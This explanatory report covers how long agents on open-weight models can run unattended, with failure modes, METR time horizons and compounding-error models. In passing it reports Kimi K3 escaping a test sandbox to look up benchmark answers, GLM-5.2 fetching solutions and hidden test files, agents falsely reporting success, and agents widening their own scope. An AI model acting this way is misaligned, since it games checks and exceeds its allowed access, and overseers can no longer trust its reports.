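# How long agents built on open-weight models can run unattended before they fail

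## What it means for an agent to run unattended, and to fail

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads an instruction, chooses an action such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses again until something ends the run. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. An agent built on such a model can work for hours or days on a machine the model's developer has never seen. A run is unattended if no human corrects, redirects or restarts the agent along the way.

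Researchers disagree about how long agents built on open-weight models can run unattended. Some expect small errors to compound until every long run fails, while others point to narrow, repetitive jobs that agents already seem to manage alone. The dispute is partly about facts and partly the result of imprecise terms, because a run can be long in at least four senses and can fail in at least five ways.

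### Open weights

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. But running an agent takes only the weights, so the distinction that matters for unattended work is between models that people can download and closed models, such as Claude and GPT, that they can use only through an online service.

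On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi scored 337 and Ergo scored 323 on an index where the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December.

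### The loop, the harness and the context window

Suppose an insurance office leaves an agent to sort the day's 400 incoming documents between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. The agent takes four steps for each document: it opens the file, reads the text, moves the file to a folder (claims, invoices, complaints) and adds a line to a log.

The model by itself only produces text. Other software, called the harness or scaffold, has to turn the words "move file 212 to Claims" into a moved file and return the result to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "harness" to cover the control loop, the sandbox in which tools run, the memory, the retry and recovery logic, and the coordination of any sub-agents. It also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A run length therefore applies to a particular model in a particular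 harness.

The context window is the amount of text the model can consider at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Ergo's window holds 1,048,576 tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. If each document adds 3,000 tokens of text and replies to the record, the night's work produces 1.2 million tokens, and the full record stops fitting at about 4:45 a.m. The harness then has to drop or summarise part of it. If the summary omits the office's rule about keeping medical letters in a restricted folder, the agent keeps sorting without it and no error message appears.

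A large context window doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when all the text fits in it. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on synthetic jobs such as arithmetic and sorting, and the accuracy of the best open model, from DeepSeek, fell from 0.909 at 4,000 tokens to 0.554 at 128,000. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties: how much text a model can attend to, how many steps a task needs, and whether a system still has a piece of information many steps later. A harness can help a model with a short window complete a task of many steps, while a system with a huge window may start every session with nothing saved from earlier ones.

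### Four measures of length

The sorting night has four different lengths.

| Measure | The sorting night | What can change it while the job stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 10 hours | Faster chips, slow tools, waiting |
| Steps | 1,600 | How many actions the harness packs into one step |
| Tokens | 1.2 million | How much the model writes before it acts |
| Human time | 20 hours, at 3 minutes a document | Who the human is, and how well they know the office |

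People quote clock time most readily, but it depends heavily on hardware. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon's standard service generates more than 400 tokens a second with Ergo, and that a faster mode on newer chips reaches 2,200. Text that takes an hour to generate on the standard service would take about eleven minutes in the faster mode.

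The number of steps matters for arguments about compounding error because each step is another chance to go wrong. Tokens determine the bill and fill the context window. The table's total of 1.2 million tokens counts each piece of text once, but the model processes far more if the harness resends the growing record at every step.

Human time needs the most care. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. The sorting night is likewise a three-minute task done 400 times. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A wrong fix early in debugging can spoil everything after it, whereas a misfiled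 letter does little harm to the next one.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the length of tasks agents can do. It is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Readers often mistake it for how long an agent can run.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

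p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the predicted chance of success, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p at 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b), so with b = 1 an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a thirty-minute horizon at 80%.

Both figures come from the same two parameters, so the fit can lower a model's 80% horizon when the model gets better at very long tasks, according to a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026).

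The estimates are rough, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the task suite of January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November.

Outside reanalyses give two more reasons for caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found almost no rise in difficulty across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated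 that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate barely changed in that analysis.

METR describes its time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task" and says it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be a running time. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a human two hours. An agent with a ten-minute horizon might run for a week, sorting documents that each take three minutes.

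An agent may succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. An operator who gives an agent the same job every night needs to know which third the job is in, and can't learn that from the horizon.

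A 50% success rate is also a low bar for work that nobody checks. According to the METR note, some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, more than METR's entire January 2026 suite contained.

### How runs end

In the simplest kind of failure, the run crashes, for example because the machine loses power, the disk fills up or an account reaches its quota. Researchers often keep crashes out of their results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a reliability study, excluded 46 of 1,368 runs because they had hit usage quotas, and METR restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks. This is sensible for measuring the model, but an unattended agent has no one to restart it, so published success rates can leave out a risk that its operator faces.

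An agent stalls when it keeps running without making progress. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents that keep retrying a failed action without changing their approach, as the office's agent might spend all night on one password-protected file. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 failures, including some in which agents explore a database until they run out of steps, without ever making the one call that would do the job. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) had even seen agents solve the task and then keep calling outside services until they hit rate limits.

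Drift is harder to notice because the agent keeps getting things done while gradually moving away from its assigned goal or constraints. It might, for example, start deleting letters that look like duplicates, though nobody asked it to. *Loop Engineering* (2026) uses "authority drift" for cases where an agent treats a broad objective as permission to widen its scope, for instance by changing another worker's code. It uses "context drift" for a different problem, in which the world changes after the agent has reasoned about it and an earlier approval becomes outdated. This can happen even if the agent hasn't changed, and a longer run leaves more time for it.

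In a meltdown, an agent that was working coherently starts behaving incoherently and rarely recovers. For example, its log might fill with entries for documents that do not exist. Anyone checking on the agent would notice a meltdown at once, whereas drift is harder to notice.

Finally, an agent may stop and report success when the result is wrong. *Loop Engineering* gives an example from software deployment in which a server returns HTTP 200, which means only that it has accepted a request, and the agent announces that the new version is live. Developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* also mentioned agents that report a task as finished when the output fails its validation checks. METR has human reviewers examine suspicious runs for this kind of failure. If nobody in the office reads the log, a false report can go unnoticed for months.

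One kind of failure often leads to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sequence in which a tool error leads to a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, and the agent ends up in an endless loop. The agent stalls, in this case, because of a fault in the infrastructure.

Saying that an agent "ran for 30 hours" means only that no crash ended the run before then. The agent may have spent 29 of those hours retrying one file, drifted from its instructions in hour six, become incoherent in hour twelve, or ended with a false report. Determining how long the agent worked properly requires a record of what it had correctly finished by each hour, based on a check that does not depend on the agent's own account.

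### Who could step in

Any operator can leave an agent unattended. If the agent uses a closed model, every step passes through servers controlled by the developer or a partner, who can suspend the account or withdraw the model. Neither has that control when the operator runs a copy of open weights on their own machines. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that open models "can't be recalled once they are downloaded".

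Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. In August, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro, but this did not change the copies of K3 that people already had.

There are partial exceptions. Many people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can cut them off, although they can take the same weights elsewhere. Some licences also restrict use. According to Lambert, the terms of Google's older Gemma models allow Google to restrict use remotely, but courts have not tested many such conditions. A licence may give a developer grounds to sue, but it does not stop a process running on a private server.

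The operator also chooses the hardware, the harness and the limits. Hardware somewhat restricts which models can run. The smallest version of Ergo is a 626-gigabyte download, according to TrustList, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The operator is free to set any limits, or none. METR stops its test runs at a set number of tokens and a set time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends hard limits as the remedy for endless loops. Without limits, a stalled agent on the operator's own server can keep running until the machine fails or someone switches it off.

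## The view that errors compound until long runs collapse

Some researchers expect every long unattended run to fail, however good the model is. They argue that an agent with even a low error rate will eventually make a mistake that ruins the job, and that a longer run gives it more chances to do so. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a version of this argument at a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wrote the argument as a formula and ran experiments on open-weight models. Their results partly support the argument and partly undermine it.

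### The arithmetic

Suppose a job takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r if all the earlier ones were right, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The agent's chance of completing the job correctly is then r^n. With r = 0.99, that chance falls to about 50% at 69 steps and 37% at 100. With r = 0.999, it falls to 50% at about 693 steps.

To find the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s, solve r^n = s:

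n = ln(s) / ln(r)

For s = 1/2 and r close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − r. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job that an agent can finish in half of its attempts. The last column below uses the 1,600 steps of the insurance office's sorting night and, for the moment, treats them as a single chain in which any error makes the whole job fail.

| Per-step reliability | Halfway point | Chance at 100 steps | Chance at 1,600 steps |
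|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 99% | 85% |

For any r below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the assumptions hold, an agent meant to run indefinitely will eventually fail, and a better model only postpones the failure.

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same equation. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes scores on a short test, because agents at either level nearly always pass, but it makes the feasible job ten times longer. METR's 2025 data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling requires only that the error rate halve, so run lengths can grow exponentially even as the gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

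### A half-life in human time

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by counting minutes of human working time instead. In Ord's model the hazard rate is constant: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however far it has got, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of completing a task that takes a human time t is then

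S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord laid this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

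Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The task length at which it succeeds with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. That multiple is about 0.32 for 80% reliability, 1/69 for 99% and 1/690 for 99.9%. An agent with a two-hour half-life could do tasks that take a person 39 minutes with 80% reliability, but could reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

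METR's own measurements show a steeper drop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard rate predicts about three times. One possible explanation is that the hazard rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how people die and machine parts wear out. In terms of the 50% horizon, it can be written

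S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's half-life. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard rate.

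The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two versions give:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 16-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |
| Chance of completing a 30-minute task | 84% | 74% |
| Longest task at 99% reliability | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

A falling hazard rate improves an agent's chances on very long tasks but makes it less dependable on short ones. The six-second figure is a long extrapolation and deserves little trust. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, and each fit better for seven models. Even so, according to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

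### Why success curves cannot show what happens inside a run

The short tasks in METR's data are different tasks from the long ones, rather than shorter versions of them. The hazard rate can therefore appear to fall with task length even when it doesn't fall during any single run.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks. If its hazard rate were the same on all tasks, that figure would imply 12% on four-hour tasks, but the actual average is 36%, almost all from the easier tasks. Anyone looking only at the averages would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works, although its hazard rate is constant on every task.

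Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull success curve with k of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or even from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. Hamilton's estimates therefore do not show that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

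If an agent attempts each task several times and always passes some but always fails others, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Mixing such tasks flattens the average curve, so success on each individual task must fall more steeply than the average. When Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data, the hazard rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five that Zhao could analyse the same way in the newer release.

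But this result also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, and found that it did not hold. Each task was a chain of calculations in which the model multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version.

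Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained about half of the loss for gpt-oss-20b and most of it for Qwen3-8B, where they added only 144 tokens.

So r isn't a fixed property of a model. A developer who measures it on short jobs and raises it to the nth power may badly overestimate the agent's chances of completing long ones. Zhao's tasks involved no tools, and nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary agent work. Whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs is on Chen and colleagues' list of open problems.

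### Mittal's measurements of decay

A more direct approach is to build tasks of the same kind at different lengths and count the successes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with nine models, six of them open, ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. The analysis covers 10,664 runs.

The synthetic tasks fell into four families. In three, the model received a series of operations and had to report the final result after tracking account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or applying edits to a short string of text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling an inspection tool. Each call revealed only the next node, so the agent couldn't plan the route in advance.

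Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each of the 36 combinations of model and task family: a geometric curve like r^n, a straight line, and a threshold at which success suddenly drops. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of them. The string-editing tasks had the steepest decline of the three non-tool families, because one wrong edit corrupts everything after it.

The tool-use results were the worst. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded for chains of 2 to 16 hops, where each hop goes from one node to the next.

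| Model | Weights | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Open | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
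| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Closed | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Closed | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on 2-hop chains (in the text, Mittal describes eight as perfect or nearly perfect), and none succeeded more than a third of the time on 16-hop chains. An operator who had tested Qwen2.5-72B on chains of up to 4 hops would have seen no failures.

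The individual figures are rough because each seems to come from only 15 attempts (all are multiples of one fifteenth). If so, DeepSeek-V3's score of 0.27 at 16 hops means four successes, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. Small samples may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops than at 4.

The strongest models declined faster than r^n predicts. Under the formula, doubling the number of hops squares the chance of success, so Qwen2.5-72B's 0.87 at 8 hops should have fallen to about 0.75 at 16, but it fell to 0.13. Llama-3.3-70B should have fallen from 0.67 to 0.44, but it fell to zero. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which is consistent with this faster decline. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.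 Shortening the agent's context made the decline steeper.

Per-step reliability rose with model size, but it stayed below 1 on every task that wasn't trivial for the model. Mittal concludes that collapse at sufficient length is a mathematical certainty. The formula does imply this, but it doesn't establish whether collapse comes after 20 steps or 20 million, and these experiments can't show when it would come for current models. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and are far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. The tasks are also artificial, and Mittal ran out of budget before completing the longest tool-use condition.

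Mittal's projection to longer tasks is also hard to interpret. Mittal uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and reports expected success of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps gives about 2% at 8 steps and practically nothing at 100, so the published figures can't come from that average alone.

These figures could come from projecting each model and task separately and then averaging the results. Combinations with r close to 1 would still succeed at 100 steps, long after the others had failed. In that case, the 24% mostly reflects how many of the tasks were easy for the models, and an operator can learn little from it about how any particular agent would do.

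### When errors lead to more errors

Mittal's models became less accurate as they went on, possibly because the growing record made each new step harder or because earlier mistakes caused later ones. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B did best in this part of the study, but the chance that it had made no mistake fell below one half within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 0.99 per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

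The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that all of them were correct, or a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct record, large open models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so the length of the record was not their main problem. But even these larger models did worse the more errors the record contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

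If all agents behaved like this, r^n would overestimate the chance of success, because r would fall after the first mistake. However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models running in thinking mode, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four when it had to answer directly, while R1, the thinking version, did more than 100. GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. None of the open models in Mittal's study is a thinking model, which is another reason not to apply those results to current agents.

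Thinking doesn't remove every effect of length, though. Both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering, and both did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer. Adding numbers is also far simpler than real agent work. Sinha and colleagues examined published records of failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on descriptions of the failures, which can't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

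### What if the steps are independent, or the agent recovers?

The formula assumes that every step depends on the ones before it, which is roughly true of debugging but not of the sorting night. With r = 0.99, the chance of a night without mistakes is about one in ten million. But each document is a separate chain of four steps with a 96% chance of going right, so the agent would make a mistake on about 16 of the 400 documents. With r = 0.999, it would make a mistake on one or two. Whether this counts as failure depends on how serious a misfiled document is for the office.

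The experiments support this distinction. When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look up numbers, or only to add pairs of numbers, accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs, but it declined when the models had to carry a total from one turn to the next. Separate items can still interfere with one another if they share a prompt. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with 24 independent calculations, and it got all of them right in 99.9% of runs. When the prompt contained 48, success on the first 24 was 3.6 percentage points lower.

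The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs its own mistakes, which is false for many agents. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 recovered from 60.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, and recovery typically took two steps.

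If an agent with a per-step reliability of r = 0.99 recovers from 61% of its errors and the rest are fatal, it performs like an agent with a per-step reliability of about 0.996 that never recovers. The run length at which its chance of success falls to 50% rises from 69 steps to about 177. Recovery at a fixed rate allows longer runs, but the chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps.

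The benefit is larger if an error doesn't ruin the job immediately, because the agent has several chances to fix it. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. They chose these per-step probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

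Wang and colleagues' evidence from actual runs is much less encouraging. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the records. Half of the errors behind the failures had entered within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on the contradiction. When agents did respond, none of their responses removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent fixed its mistake, so it can't show how often agents repair errors.

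Duan and colleagues also included successful runs. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Hard tasks probably cause both more lasting errors and more failures, so recovery may not account for the whole gap. Still, partial recovery was no better than none, as one would expect if a single remaining error is often enough to make a task fail. About one in five runs with an unrepaired error still completed the task.

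## The view that narrow persistent tasks can already run unattended

Many of the jobs people would like to leave to an agent overnight are streams of short, separate tasks. The agent might check a server every ten minutes, sort mail, copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, or fix small bugs one after another. A mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the others. People who think agents can already do such work alone accept that errors compound over a long chain of dependent steps, but they argue that these jobs contain no such chain.

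METR relies on the same distinction when it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, not a 1,000-hour one. It treats a needle-in-a-haystack search through 10 million words the same way. METR does this to keep such jobs out of its measure of long tasks, but the same reasoning suggests that a week-long job may be no harder for an agent than its hardest single item.

### A thousand items and a thousand steps

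Suppose an agent extracts the totals from 1,000 invoices each night and gets each one right with probability 0.98. It will get about 20 wrong a night. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between 11 and 29 on about 97% of nights.

If the job were instead a chain of 1,000 steps, each 98% reliable, and any error ruined the result, the chance of finishing correctly would be 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million.

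Making the job longer also affects the two cases differently. With 10,000 invoices, the agent makes about 200 errors, which is still 2%. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a night for a month makes about 600 bad entries, but its error rate is no higher on the thirtieth night than on the first. Tests of open models on document processing, which the next section covers, found that the error rate stayed roughly constant in this way.

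### What the work has to be like

This argument holds only if the task's items can be handled separately, the results are easy to check, any one error does limited harm, and the inputs stay much the same. Jobs that look repetitive often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

A harness can help keep items separate by starting a fresh session for each one, so that a mistake on invoice 40 isn't in the text the model reads for invoice 41. But items can still affect one another through what the agent changes. When an agent handles several bug reports about the same program, a bad fix to a shared function can break code that the next fix relies on. Similarly, if the agent wrongly records in its saved notes that a supplier's totals exclude tax, it may get every later invoice from that supplier wrong.

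Checking is easy for some jobs and nearly impossible for others. The lines of an invoice should add up to its total, and a program should pass its tests. If a check catches 90% of the errors, the agent can set aside 18 of the 20 bad invoices for a person to review in the morning, and only two get through. The check has to be out of the agent's reach, though. While training the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) found that it downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden test files instead of solving the problems, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. An automatic check can also be too lenient. METR found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when it is scored algorithmically.

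The 2% figure treats all errors alike, but some errors affect more than their own item. Suppose that on one invoice in 10,000 the agent does something that ruins the whole job, such as overwriting the spreadsheet. The chance of this is about 10% on any one night and 95% over 30 nights. The compounding formula applies again to these errors, with each item as a step, even if the items are otherwise separate. The operator can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent can do, for example by letting it add rows but not delete them.

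Finally, an error rate measured in March may not hold in June. Suppose the agent reads every ordinary invoice correctly but always fails on one supplier's unusual layout, which makes up 2% of the total. Its success rate will be 98%, as in the example. If the layout grows to 30% of invoices, because that supplier sends more or others adopt it, the agent will get 300 of the 1,000 wrong. Errors with a common cause occur together, so the agent can still fail on many invoices in one night after months of good average results.

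Invoice extraction can satisfy all of this if the operator sets it up carefully. Repeated code fixes are usually easy to check but only partly separable. Monitoring is harder to judge because most checks find nothing wrong. An agent that checks a server every ten minutes makes 4,320 checks in 30 days. If only one of them falls during a real incident, an agent that never raises an alarm will be right 99.98% of the time despite missing the only incident. A monitoring agent therefore needs separate figures for missed incidents and false alarms, and it may take months to collect enough incidents to estimate the first.

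### Lambert's forecast

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that people will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation, including back-office work and new applications built around AI, and that this success will attract investment in efficient open models for particular fields. Lambert expects that closed models will dominate where a user "constantly presents new challenges", as in assistants for office professionals, because they are more robust in ways that benchmarks capture poorly.

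This division of the market fits the argument from separable tasks. A model that handles surprises badly may still do well at a job with few of them, especially if the operator can test it on that job beforehand.

But the forecast is about adoption, which can rise for other reasons, such as lower prices. Lambert proposes measuring adoption by open models' share of the API market, meaning paid access to models that a company hosts, but has so far given no usage figures. Even a large increase in that share wouldn't show that the agents run unattended, since a business may have staff review every item. The measure would also miss agents that people run on their own machines. Lambert calls local and personal agents "a sort of dark matter", a potentially massive market that most observers have ignored.

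Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* includes an advertisement for a service that deploys "24/7 AI agents in one click". The advertisement is evidence that Moonshot expects demand for agents that run continuously, but not that these agents run well.

Others extend the claim from streams of small tasks to long single projects. According to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, Moonshot has steadily increased how long its models can usefully work alone, and each increase "widens the interval between human check-ins". According to the article, agents can check their work and fix the mistakes they find. This claim therefore depends on how often agents fix their mistakes, whereas the argument from separable tasks would hold even if they never did.

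### The run lengths that developers report

Developers of open-weight models now advertise long autonomous runs. The table lists the main ones and, for comparison, Alibaba's widely quoted 35-hour run, which used a closed model, Qwen3.7-Max.

| Model | Job | Clock time | Tool calls | Human involvement reported | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Research and problem-solving with tools | Not stated | Up to 200–300 | None | No repeat reported |
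| Kimi K2.6 | Write and speed up software that runs a small language model | Over 12 hours | Over 4,000 | None | No repeat reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | Speed up a financial matching engine | 13 hours | Over 1,000 | None | No independent audit at release |
| Kimi K2.6 | Monitor systems and respond to incidents | 5 days | Not stated | None | No repeat reported |
| Kimi K3 | Design a chip | 48 hours | Not stated | None | Repository public |
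| GLM-5.1 | Speed up a vector database | Not stated | Over 6,000 | None | None at release |
| GLM-5.1 | Build a Linux-style desktop as a web application | 8 hours | Not stated | None after the first instruction | None at release |
| Qwen3.7-Max (closed) | Speed up code for an unfamiliar AI chip | About 35 hours | 1,158 | None | None at release |

The runs rank differently by duration and by tool calls. The Qwen run lasted 35 hours and the Kimi run 12, but the Kimi run made more than three times as many tool calls because the Qwen run spent much of its time compiling and testing code. The "None" entries in the table are based on developers describing their runs with words such as "autonomous", which they may have used even if an engineer restarted a crashed process or abandoned several earlier attempts.

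In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI claims only that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in sequence "without human interference". Moonshot capped runs at 300 steps in its search tests, so the top of that range is also the most those tests allowed. When a run's history outgrew the context window, the harness hid all earlier tool results.

The later runs are much longer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes an agent that wrote software in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run a small model on a Mac. Over 14 rounds of revision, the agent raised the model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens a second. In the 13-hour run, another agent tried 12 strategies on exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source trading engine, and changed more than 4,000 lines of code. Moonshot reports that the engine's throughput more than doubled. According to Particle.news' *Moonshot AI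 Releases Kimi K2.6*, nobody outside the company had audited that result at release.

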